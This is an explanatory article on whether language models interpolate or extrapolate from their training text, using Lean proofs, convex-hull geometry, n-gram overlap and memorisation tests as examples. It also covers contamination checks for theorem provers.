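# Interpolation and extrapolation in large language models: new text versus new concepts

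## The distinction and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that generates text using statistical patterns learned from an enormous body of existing text, called its training data. Some of its output repeats that text word for word, and some has never been written before. People often describe how far the output goes beyond the training data using two terms from statistics. Interpolation means producing an output within the range covered by the training data, and extrapolation means producing one outside it. This range can be defined in several ways, so the same output can count as extrapolation by one measure and interpolation by another. For example, a new sentence can be outside the range of word sequences in the training data but contain only concepts that already appear there.

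No natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) has 27 as its square, because 5 squared is 25, 6 squared is 36, and no natural number lies between 5 and 6. A user might ask a model to write this proof in Lean, a computer language for mathematics in which a program can check every step. The model's training text may contain no Lean proof of this claim, although any large collection of text contains plenty about squares.

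If its training text did contain one, the model can simply copy it. If the training text contained a Lean proof that 2 is not a square, the model can get by with a light modification, changing the numbers and keeping the rest. With nothing that close to hand, it has to write new text about familiar concepts: it has met squares, inequalities and the Lean language, but no proof that looks like the one it needs. The remaining possibility is a new concept, one that the training text did not supply. The claim about 27 does not call for one, though it is easy to imagine what one would look like. Every square contains each of its prime factors an even number of times, and 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, so 27 is not a square. Suppose a model's training text held no trace of that idea about prime factors, and the model hit on it while looking for a proof. It would then have gone beyond its training text in concept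 as well as in wording. (For real models the example is hypothetical, since the idea appears in any introduction to number theory.)

These four labels describe how an output relates to the model's training text. The same few lines of Lean could be a copy when one model writes them and new text when another does, so a reader cannot tell which they are from the lines alone.

### How a language model learns and writes

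Developers first split text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the next step, pre-training, as learning to predict either the next token or tokens hidden from the middle of a passage. Chatbots mostly rely on next-token prediction. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

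The model writes by repeating this prediction. It picks a token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again until it reaches a stop condition. Cao (2025), in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, uses invented citations as an example of what this can produce. A chatbot asked for a reference may combine a likely title, author and journal with a likely-looking identifier to cite an article that does not exist. The same process also produces real citations and memorised proofs.

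*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another 50 or 100 billion to prepare the models for long documents. Some of the material in later stages was generated by other models. "Training text" must therefore cover everything a model learned from, including text that people wrote for the purpose and text that models generated. The Olmo team released the whole collection, so researchers can trace a model's reasoning back to the data behind it. Outsiders cannot do this for most leading models because the developers do not publish the training text.

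The later stages are not all imitation, and this matters for the four cases. Supervised fine-tuning still is. Developers collect questions together with answers they want, and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. In the notation of *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), the quantity to minimise, averaged over the collection, is

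$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where x is the question, y_t is token number t of the given answer, y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it, and π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that token. The sum is small when the model finds the given answer probable, token by token.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answer instead of being given one, and a scoring system rates it. The update then raises the probability of answers that did better than a baseline and lowers the probability of those that did worse. The size of each change depends on the advantage, A(x,y), which measures how good the answer was relative to others. The score may come from a second model that learned from human rankings. For mathematics and code, it can come from checking whether the answer is right, a method that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)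 lists as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used reinforcement learning inside Lean.

So a model can be rewarded for a proof that no person ever wrote down. "It predicts the next word of its training text" is therefore a fair description of pre-training but a poor one of the training that follows. However, the reward can only strengthen answers that the model already produces occasionally. If every sampled proof fails the check, there is no correct proof to reward.

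### Lean, Mathlib and formal proof

The one-line argument about 25 and 36 is an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose that leaves the obvious steps to the reader. A formal proof is written in a computer language and includes everything the checking program needs. Leonardo de Moura started Lean, one such language, at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the project's introduction, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, every inference and every step of a calculation must follow from earlier definitions and theorems, and ultimately from basic axioms.

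Comparing prose with code shows most clearly what this requires of a writer. *Proofs with structure*, a chapter of Heather Macbeth's Lean textbook, proves in prose that no natural number squares to 2, using the same too-small-or-too-large argument as for 27, and then starts on the Lean version. The prose proof assumes without comment that every natural number is either at most 1 or at least 2. In Lean this fact is a lemma, a small proved statement used as a step in other proofs, and the writer has to cite it by name, `le_or_succ_le`. The writer also has to cite a lemma, `ne_of_lt`, for the fact that a number smaller than 2 cannot equal 2. A human reader accepts both facts as common knowledge.

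Writers can hand over much of this labour to tactics, commands that carry out a proof step or search for one. Here is a complete Lean proof of the claim about 27, three lines long after the statement:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (m : ℕ) : m ^ 2 ≠ 27 := by
  intro h
  have : m ≤ 5 := by nlinarith
  interval_cases m <;> simp at h
```

The first line of the proof assumes that m squared is 27 and names this assumption `h`. The second states that m is at most 5 and proves it with `nlinarith`, a tactic that looks for a contradiction by multiplying and adding inequalities. In the third, `interval_cases` splits the problem into the six remaining cases, from m = 0 to m = 5, and `simp` calculates each square and shows that it is not 27. The second line corresponds to the step "36 is too large", and the third replaces the step "25 is too small" with six separate calculations.

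Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements still to prove, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, tactics build a detailed proof object that a core program called the kernel checks, so a faulty tactic leads at worst to a confusing error message, not a false theorem. Rothgang tells newcomers in *Introduction to Mathlib* that Lean is not a form of AI. A person or a language model writes the proof, and Lean checks it.

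The three lines above are themselves a light modification of a proof from a public forum. In *2 is not a square*, Macbeth (2022) asked for a slick way to prove that claim after several standard tools had failed. The first reply needed three helper lemmas, and its author called the result terrible. Within an hour the thread had a three-line version, although the person who posted it admitted to not having a good sense of what `nlinarith` can and cannot do. Everyone could see that the claim was true, but it took time to find decent Lean text for it. The next day another participant posted a general lemma stating that a number strictly between n² and (n+1)² is not a square. The thread applied it to 2 and to 43, and with n = 5 it also shows that 27 is not a square.

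Formal proofs can also go out of date, even though the arithmetic they prove does not change. In a Lean community thread from August 2025, a user reported that a proof that 2 is not a square, written with the single tactic `decide`, had stopped working after a change to the library. If a model had reproduced that previously correct proof exactly, it would have failed with the new version.

Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and proved theorems that volunteers maintain. Almost everyone who writes mathematics in Lean builds on it, because starting from the axioms each time would be impractical. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* count 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems, and van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, announced that the code had reached two million lines on October 28, 2025. A language model can use Mathlib's definitions and theorems in its proofs, and can also train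 on its text to learn what Lean proofs look like. Model-generated proofs have since added a good deal to the stock of formal text. *OProver* (2026) describes a Lean training collection of 51.8 billion tokens, which includes model-generated proofs that Lean had checked.

### Where the terms come from

Interpolation and extrapolation were statistical terms long before anyone applied them to chatbots. Cao traces their link with language to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worked during the Second World War on predicting a projectile's path from its earlier positions. In a 1942 report, Wiener treated a message the same way, as a series in which earlier values help to predict later ones. Andrey Kolmogorov had published on the same mathematical problem in 1939. The range is easy to state for a series of numbers, but not for text. One approach represents passages as points in space and tests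 whether a new point falls inside the region that the old ones enclose, but this has its own difficulties.

The distinction between textual and conceptual extrapolation comes from section 6.1 of *Large Language Models' Understanding of Math* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, November 2023). Yousefzadeh and Cao say that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, extrapolates constantly and to varying degrees. Rephrasing a passage may take it very slightly beyond its training text, while writing a poem or inventing a fact may take it much further. They then distinguish extrapolation "in the textual space" from extrapolation on a conceptual level. Textual extrapolation is writing strings unlike any in the training text, whether or not the concepts are familiar. Conceptual extrapolation is using or forming a concept that the training text did not supply.

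They claim that GPT-4 failed to prove a handful of simple statements in Lean, including the one about 27, because it had no formal proofs of those statements to learn from, not because the mathematics was unfamiliar. They write that the failures were "not cases of conceptual extrapolation, but of textual extrapolation".

In a formal language, knowledge of the language is hard to separate completely from knowledge of the mathematics. A proof in Lean may require knowing that the `interval_cases` tactic exists, and also having the mathematical idea of first finding an upper limit for m so that only a few cases remain. When a model's attempt at the proof fails, it may lack either piece of knowledge, or it may have both and fail to combine them.

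### Why the difference matters

The distinction matters most obviously for test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. If the questions or their answers were in the training text, which is called contamination, a high score may reflect only memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that most developers neither track nor disclose this. Removing exact copies of the questions only partly helps, since a model can also reach the right answer by changing two numbers in a published solution. Such a score is a reasonable guide to how the model will do on questions very similar to those in the test, but a weak one for problems unlike any that have been published.

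The same uncertainty affects how much to trust a single answer. Models still state falsehoods fluently, and the same report notes that users tend to believe them because of the fluency. If errors grew more common with distance from the training text, a measure of that distance would be a useful warning, and Yousefzadeh and Cao suggest that a model should decline to answer when it would have to extrapolate too far. But distance alone can't show whether an answer is correct, since a false citation and a valid new proof may both be unlike anything in the training text. In formal mathematics, a proof can be trusted wherever its text came from, once Lean has accepted it and a reader has checked that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

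The remedy also depends on what the model lacks. A model that lacks formal text can be trained on more of it or given a search tool. Yousefzadeh and Cao favour the search tool because they see theorem proving as mostly retrieving the right lemmas from a library such as Mathlib. Neither remedy would do much for a model that lacked the idea of a square. A model that has the vocabulary and the ideas but cannot combine them probably needs practice, with a checker to identify which attempts worked.

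## Interpolation and extrapolation as geometry

In the earliest statistical work, interpolation and extrapolation referred to time. Kolmogorov and Wiener studied stationary series, whose statistical pattern stays the same as time passes. As Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) summarise in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, extrapolating meant predicting later values from past and present ones, and interpolating meant estimating a value at a moment between observations. Given noon temperatures for Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, an estimate for Wednesday is interpolation and a forecast for Friday is extrapolation, even if Friday's temperature falls between Monday's and Tuesday's.

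Kolmogorov worked out how small the average squared error of this kind of extrapolation could be. According to Cao, Wiener learned of this result only at the end of 1941, when the wartime report was almost finished, and claimed to have gone further by finding the formulas for the best prediction. Wiener judged a method by the probability that it would "yield an answer correct within certain bounds".

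Under this definition, a chatbot always extrapolates, even when it recites a famous poem word for word, because the next token comes after all the tokens so far. Order in time therefore can't distinguish copied text from new text, so most later researchers use position in space instead.

### The convex hull

If each item in a dataset has several measurements, those measurements can serve as the coordinates of a point. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them all, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) defines it. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points never leaves it. On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest value to the largest. On a flat page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In general it contains every weighted average of the points:

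$$\text{Hull}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\Big\{\lambda_1x_1+\dots+\lambda_nx_n \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n=1\Big\}$$

A new point is interpolation if it lies inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolation if it lies outside. A computer can check this without constructing the hull, by searching for weights that produce the new point.

In one dimension the rule is easy to apply and often useful. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trains a small model on a sine curve between −π and π. The model predicts well inside that interval and badly outside it. But a point inside the hull can be far from any data. If the training points form a ring, the hull includes the empty middle. *Everything all at once* (2025), which uses hulls to study exposure to mixtures of pesticides, cautions that regions inside the hull may contain few or no observations.

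### Why almost everything is outside in high dimensions

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and the rule behaves strangely with numbers like that. Suppose there are n training points with d coordinates each, and that the coordinates are continuous and independent of one another. On any one coordinate, the new point's value and the n training values are n + 1 numbers from the same source, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank. It is the largest with probability 1/(n+1) and the smallest with the same probability. Otherwise it falls between the training extremes. The probability of this happening on all d coordinates is

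$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d$$

With 1,000 training points, the probability is 0.998 for one coordinate, about 0.82 for 100, about 0.135 for 1,000, and about 2 in a billion for 10,000.

These figures are upper bounds on the chance of landing in the hull. A point whose coordinates all fall within the training data's ranges lies in a box around that data, and the hull fits inside the box without filling its corners. At d = 1,000, the bound is 0.135, but the actual chance is zero, because a thousand points span at most 999 dimensions and their hull has no volume in the larger space.

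More data helps with the box much more than with the hull. A million training points would raise the box probability at d = 10,000 to 0.98. For the hull, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull tends to 0 if the number of training points is below

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 1 if it is above. At d = 100 this threshold is about 11 trillion points, and two more dimensions nearly double it. (The theorem concerns the limit of large d, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

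Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections. They reduced each image to either a patch from its centre or a shrunken copy, then measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. That share fell exponentially as they used more coordinates, and became negligible long before they used the full image.

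They then tried embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for an input, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to get similar lists. Their network produced 512 numbers per image, of which they kept 10, 20 or 30 at random. For a network already trained on ImageNet, these shares of the test images fell inside the hull:

| Test images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
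| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Using all 512 numbers could only lower the shares of points inside the hull, since a point outside the hull on some of its coordinates is also outside it when all the coordinates are used.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that models in current use are almost always extrapolating. They add that because these models also perform well, being outside the hull is a poor indicator of how a model will do on new data. Cao accepts most of this but objects to the word "always", because in lower dimensions only some predictions need extrapolation, and because a term that covers everything starts to sound banal. The second objection seems right, because a label that applies to every test image can't explain why a model gets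 some of them wrong.

A point's distance from the hull is more informative than whether it is inside or outside. Yousefzadeh measured this distance in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021). Every test image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, was outside the training hull, but by only 10% of the hull's diameter on average and never by more than 27%. The way a classifier divides up the inside of the hull limits how far wrong it can go this close to the edge.

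### Measuring along a curved surface

The main reply to Balestriero and colleagues is that they drew the hull in the wrong space. If 360 training points lie on a circle, one at each degree, their hull is a polygon with 360 sides. A new point on the circle halfway between two neighbours lies outside that polygon by about 0.004% of the radius. But the angle alone gives a point's position on the circle, and the new point's angle is halfway between those of two training points.

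François Chollet argues in *Deep Learning with Python* that real data are like this. He describes natural images as lying on a latent manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and holds that networks succeed by interpolating along that surface. Manning, the book's publisher, uses handwritten digits as the example in its chapter summary, *Fundamentals of machine learning*. Averaging two digits pixel by pixel usually doesn't produce a digit, but every point on the surface of digits is one.

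The same choice arises inside language models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) takes the directions in a model's internal activity for two values of a quantity, 300 and 400, and uses them to estimate the direction for 350. Both directions are arrows of length 1, so their tips lie on a sphere. A plain average gives an arrow shorter than 1, because its tip falls inside the sphere, while a formula that follows the sphere's surface keeps the length at 1.

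Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They generated points along a curve, where one number is enough to specify a position, and the chance that a new point fell inside the hull still dropped sharply as the curve wound through more dimensions. That chance depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data. They are right about the hull, but the circle shows why this would not persuade Chollet, because the dispute is over whether to use a flat hull at all.

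Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) tested the reply experimentally in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. The networks classified digits and small photographs, and the last layer before the output had 128 neurons. A second network compressed those 128 values into fewer numbers and then reconstructed them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the classifier to work as well as before. In a space with so few dimensions, nearly all the test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images, compared with about half in 16 dimensions.

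The half-and-half case let Bonnasse-Gahot test whether being inside the hull matters, by comparing hull membership with distance to the nearest training image as predictors of a correct answer. Distance accounted for most of the predictive power, while membership was an unreliable predictor from one network to another. Networks usually classified an image correctly if it was just outside the hull but close to a training image, and an image far from any training image was at risk of being misclassified even if it was inside the hull.

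Reducing data to fewer dimensions can mislead, though. Each corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but this was no longer visible when Balestriero and colleagues used eight standard methods to draw high-dimensional cubes in two dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot can partly answer this objection, because the classifier kept its accuracy after the reduction. Yousefzadeh's *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) treats the space where every test image falls inside the hull as imaginary, and reports that even in a feature space the distance to the hull is not negligible.

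Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both accounts are probably right. Most predictions are close to interpolation on the surface and are also extrapolation from the hull. These descriptions are compatible because they use different spaces. Freeborn adds that networks probably do poorly off the surface.

One of Freeborn's examples, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, shows that whether a case counts as interpolation or extrapolation can depend on the space used to represent it. Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It handled nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so this looks like failed interpolation. In binary, however, every even number ends in 0, so the final 1 of an odd number lies outside the range of the training data,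 and the same failure is failed extrapolation.

### Fitting the training data exactly

Machine-learning researchers also use "interpolation" in a different sense, to mean that a model fits its training data with zero error, like a curve that passes through every point on a graph. Mikhail Belkin's survey *Fit without fear* (2021) uses the word this way in its subtitle, which includes the phrase "through the prism of interpolation".

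The usage comes from a puzzle about large networks. Older theory predicted that a model flexible enough to fit every training example would also fit the noise and do badly on new data. According to Freeborn, error on new data rises around the size at which a network first fits its training set perfectly, called the interpolation threshold, but falls again as the network grows further. This pattern is called double descent.

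A model with zero training error fits its training points exactly, but a new point can lie anywhere. A curve through ten points can give a value between them or far to the right of them. Cao cites Belkin's work for the view that models do not extrapolate, which seems to confuse interpolation as exact fit with interpolation as prediction between known points. The exact-fit sense hardly applies to pre-training language models, since the same opening words continue differently in different documents and no model can predict all the continuations with certainty.

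### From images to text

None of the hull measurements above used text, and text has no obvious coordinates. A simple scheme gives every possible word at every position its own coordinate, set to 1 if the word is there and 0 if not. Each passage is then a corner of a high-dimensional cube. Since no corner lies in the hull of the others, a passage counts as interpolation only if the training text contains exactly that passage. A copied proof with one number changed, a new proof about familiar ideas and a proof built on a new concept all count as extrapolation.

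Distance does better, but the result depends on how one measures it. Changing one word of "27 is not a square" gives "25 is not a square", which is false. The paraphrase "No natural number has 27 as its square" is seven word insertions, deletions or substitutions away from the original. Edit distance therefore places the false sentence nearer to the original than the paraphrase is, whereas an embedding that captured the meaning well would place the paraphrase close by.

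Chollet's argument depends on a smooth surface, and a language model's token embeddings may not form one. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests whether the neighbourhood of each token is smooth, and finds that in several open models it frequently is not. It predicts that the answers to two prompts with the same meaning can differ in stability if one prompt contains a token whose neighbourhood is not smooth. The test covers only the embeddings of single tokens at the model's input, so the representations of whole passages deeper in the network could still be smoother.

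Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, drop the hull and define extrapolation for language models by distance from the training support, the set of text openings that the model saw in training. Their measure, extrapolation uncertainty, is

$$U(\delta)=\sup_{X'}\ \sup_{P,\,P'}\ \mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid X'),\,P'(\cdot\mid X')\big)$$

Here X′ is any opening within distance δ of the training support, and P and P′ are any two models of a given class that make identical predictions on every training opening. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities the two models give to the same set of next tokens. It ranges from 0 for full agreement to 1 for no overlap. The term "sup" means the largest value the expression can reach or approach. So U(δ) is the largest disagreement, at distance δ or less, between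 models that agree on every training opening. U(δ) is zero when δ is zero and never falls as δ grows.

This definition is closer to what people worry about than the hull is, because it measures what the training text leaves undecided. But it describes a class of models, not one answer from one model. A very flexible class will contain pairs of models that agree on all the training text and disagree completely on text one word away, which pushes the measure to its maximum. Also, although Cen and colleagues call their distance semantic, their example is Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences differ. By that count, "27 is not a square" and "25 is not a square" are very close, even though only the first is true.

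To fix this, they replace each opening with a randomly altered version, for instance by inserting synonyms, during both training and use. If an unfamiliar opening leads to the same altered versions as a familiar one, the model can treat it as familiar and interpolate instead of extrapolating. With three small models, the largest of which had 1.3 billion parameters, the method produced the most human-like continuations in all but one of the reported combinations of model and dataset.

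### How much the labels predict

The terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" work best when a writer specifies the space first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) asks a language model to predict a function's values at inputs far outside the familiar range of −5 to 5. For bell-shaped functions, the model correctly gave values close to zero. This is extrapolation in the space of input values. But bell curves are common in any large collection of text, so the model needs no unfamiliar concept to give that answer.

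Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) use the hull more loosely in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They claim that a language model cannot reliably do a task that requires going outside the hull of its training data "in an appropriate vector space", or that meets either of two other conditions, one about causal reasoning and one about events after training. They asked a model for data from an electrical experiment with diodes and compared the result with real measurements. Noise in the real voltage and current readings left mismatches with Ohm's law of about 0.006 ohms. The mismatches in the generated data were around 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is practically zero.

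The generated data were clearly wrong, but the hull does little to explain why. Kimuya and colleagues say that the experiment meets all three conditions, so its failure can't show which one mattered. Measurement noise is also a familiar idea in physics writing. A simpler explanation is that the model's script calculated one quantity from the others without adding independent noise.

Their case illustrates a general objection to the terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation". Any real task has many aspects, and a new instance will be inside the training range on some and outside it on others. A request for a Lean proof about 27 is inside the range in subject, language and probably length, but it may be outside in its exact wording or combination of tactics. A critic who picks the aspect after seeing the result can always call a failure extrapolation and can call a success interpolation, so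 the terms used this way don't predict results.

The objection has less force when the distance is measured. Bonnasse-Gahot fixed a space and a distance measure, and the distance then predicted which images the networks would get wrong. A claim that a language model failed because a proof was too far from its training text could be as well supported, but it would need a stated measure, such as shared runs of words or closeness of embeddings, and evidence that errors rise with distance when the mathematics stays equally hard.

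## Copying and lightly changing the training text

When researchers can search a model's training text, the easiest way to measure how far an output departs from it is to check for shared wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and an output's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that appear nowhere in the training text. A passage copied word for word from a training document scores zero. Original prose scores close to zero for pairs of words, because nearly every common pair already appears in the training text, but it scores much higher for runs of ten.

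There are several degrees of light change between a copy and a new text, and software engineers have names for them. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, use a standard classification of copied code:

| Type | What stays the same | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact clone | The code itself | Spacing, comments and layout |
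| Renamed clone | The structure | Names, values and types |
| Near-miss clone | Most of the statements | Some statements |
| Semantic clone | What the code does | How it does it |

Exact clones are verbatim copies. Renamed clones are the clearest case of template reuse, which keeps a text's structure and fills in new names or numbers. Near-miss clones resemble near-copying in prose, where a few words differ.

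Gurioli and colleagues look for the sources of only exact and renamed clones. A near-miss or semantic clone may rework one file or generalise over many, so it may have no single source. The boundary between lightly modified text and new text about familiar concepts is blurred for the same reason.

### The same proof with new names

Suppose the training text contains this Lean proof that the square of x − y is positive when x and y differ:

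```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (h : x ≠ y) : 0 < (x - y) ^ 2 := by
  have hxy : x - y ≠ 0 := sub_ne_zero.mpr h
  positivity
```

The second line uses a Mathlib lemma to show that x − y is not zero, and the tactic `positivity` does the rest. A model then writes:

```lean
example (a b : ℝ) (hne : a ≠ b) : 0 < (a - b) ^ 2 := by
  have hsub : a - b ≠ 0 := sub_ne_zero.mpr hne
  positivity
```

The theorem and the proof are the same. If each name, number and symbol counts as one token, each version has 38 tokens, and the renaming changes only 11 of them. But those 11 are scattered, so they interrupt nearly all the longer runs:

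| Length of run | Runs in the renamed proof | Runs also in the original | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 38 | 27 | 71% |
| 3 tokens | 36 | 11 | 31% |
| 5 tokens | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| 8 tokens | 31 | 0 | 0% |

The three five-token runs that survive the renaming are `) : 0 < (`, `) ^ 2 := by` and `^ 2 := by have`, which could come from many unrelated proofs. The two proofs share no run of eight tokens, so the eight-token measure counts the renamed one as completely novel. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have used rules of about this strength to look for contamination. The Llama 3 team looked for shared runs of eight tokens, and OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. The two proofs have no string that long in common either. Low overlap therefore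 can't show that a proof contains a new idea, or even that anyone rethought it.

### Searching the whole training text

Comparing two proofs is easy, but searching a model's training text is harder because it may run to trillions of tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches between a model's answer and the model's full training text. OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a predecessor of Olmo 3 and the largest model the tool covers, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

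The tool uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows. Any run of words in the training text therefore begins some entry, and the tool can find it by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest run starting there that also occurs in the training text. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones, keeps those that are long or contain rare words, and shows up to ten training documents for each. On 98 answers averaging 458 tokens, this took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

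One of their examples is a correct answer to a combinatorics problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. The tool found this step, word for word, in the text used for the later stages of training:

$$\binom{10}{4}=\frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!}=210$$

This is weak evidence of copying, because anyone who calculates the number from the formula will write nearly the same line. Formal proofs contain many such lines, since Lean often allows only one natural way to cite a lemma. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents they retrieve as causes of the answer.

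Exact search also misses copies in which names have been changed. Gurioli and colleagues tested this by taking fragments of code from a collection of 100,000 snippets, replacing some of the frequent names in each fragment with random strings, and searching for the snippet it came from. They scored each search 1 if the true source came first in the results, 1/2 if it came second, and so on, then averaged the scores to get the mean reciprocal rank. For fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 44.3% and their own system scored 89.6%. For fragments of 7 tokens, OLMoTrace did better, 26.1% to 10.5%, because such short fragments seldom contain a changed name.

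The system first uses embeddings to pick 100 likely sources, then ranks them by comparing sets of fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from stretches of five characters. A new name alters only the fingerprints around it, so the rest still match. The fragments came from known files, not a language model, so these results describe the search tools, not how often models rename what they copy.

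### Five checks for a Lean prover

Developers of theorem provers have a practical reason to detect renamed copies, since a benchmark problem in the training text would inflate a prover's score. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two main language models to write Lean proofs and tested them on MiniF2F and PutnamBench, collections of competition problems stated in Lean. Before training, they compared their training examples with these benchmarks in five ways and discarded any example that matched in at least one.

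Leang and colleagues began with hashing. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and two different texts almost never have the same one. Before hashing, they removed differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and punctuation in prose, or comments and formatting in Lean. They also gave the variables in each Lean statement standard names, so this check should already match the two statements about (x − y)². But hashing can't detect partial similarity, because even adding a redundant assumption to a copied problem changes the hash completely.

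An n-gram check detects the copy with the added assumption because most of its wording is intact. Leang and colleagues discarded any example that shared a 10-gram in prose or a 5-gram in Lean, where the text is less varied. If the tokens are like those counted above, this rule is strict for Lean, because `) ^ 2 := by` would match every theorem whose statement ends in a squared bracket.

Rewording can remove every shared run. "Two different real numbers have a difference whose square is positive" has no ten-word run in common with "if x and y are unequal then (x − y)² is greater than zero". To detect paraphrases, Leang and colleagues used an embedding model that turns each statement into 3,584 numbers. They compared two statements u and v by cosine similarity,

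$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The difficulty is where to draw the line. A low threshold removes different problems that happen to sound alike, and a high one lets paraphrases through. When removing duplicates within the easy part of their own training set, they settled on 0.75 after a small trial.

The structural equivalence check compares the trees that Lean builds from the statements, and it needs no threshold. The theorem about (x − y)² can also begin with `∀ x y : ℝ, x ≠ y →`, which puts the variables and the assumption after the colon. This changes the text and therefore the hash, but in Lean the two versions are exactly the same theorem. An embedding would probably put them close together, though perhaps not close enough to pass the threshold.

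For the last check, Leang and colleagues removed the variable names and constants from each proof, leaving a skeleton of tactics, and looked for training proofs with nearly the same skeleton as a benchmark proof. A proof that 43 is not a square can follow the proof for 27 line by line, with 43 in place of 27 and an upper limit of 6 in place of 5. The theorems differ, so they are not structurally equivalent, but the proofs have identical skeletons. Of the checks, comparing skeletons comes closest to detecting light modification, but it works poorly on short proofs. The skeleton of the proof about (x − y)² is just `have` followed by `positivity`, and many otherwise unrelated proofs have the same one.

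In describing the checks, Leang and colleagues don't say how many examples each one removed, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. They also checked only the text they added. Both provers started from existing Qwen3 models, and the checks would have missed a benchmark proof in Qwen3's own training text. A training example that proves a different theorem by the same idea, using other tactics and other words, can also pass all five checks. It probably should pass, because most people would want a prover to learn an idea from one problem and apply it to another.

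### Telling memory from a good guess

Overlap between an answer and the training text doesn't show that the model memorized the text. To test for memorization, researchers usually give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a training document and have it always pick the most probable next token. They then check whether its continuation matches the other 50 tokens exactly.

A model may guess a correct continuation without having memorised it, especially if the continuation is short. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training text of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended, which the model could not have memorised. Each passage had a 50-token opening and an ending of either 10 or 50 tokens.

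| Length of ending | Reproduced from the training text | False-positive rate, from later passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

So about a quarter of the 10-token endings that seem memorized may just be predictable. The false-positive rate for 50-token endings comes from a single later passage, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. A ten-token match in a Lean proof should be even weaker evidence of memorization, since formal code is more repetitive than an encyclopedia.

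The same comparison also works with probabilities, which are more informative than a yes or no. The probability that a model writes a given ending is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Cooper and colleagues use this as a passage's score. With N passages that the model can't have seen, W₁ to W_N, they calculate for a passage s

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{\,i:\text{score}(W_i)\ge \text{score}(s)\,\}}{N+1}$$

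A small value means that few unseen passages are as probable as s, so the model has probably memorised s. With 5,000 unseen passages, the value can't fall below 1/5,001, or about 0.02%.

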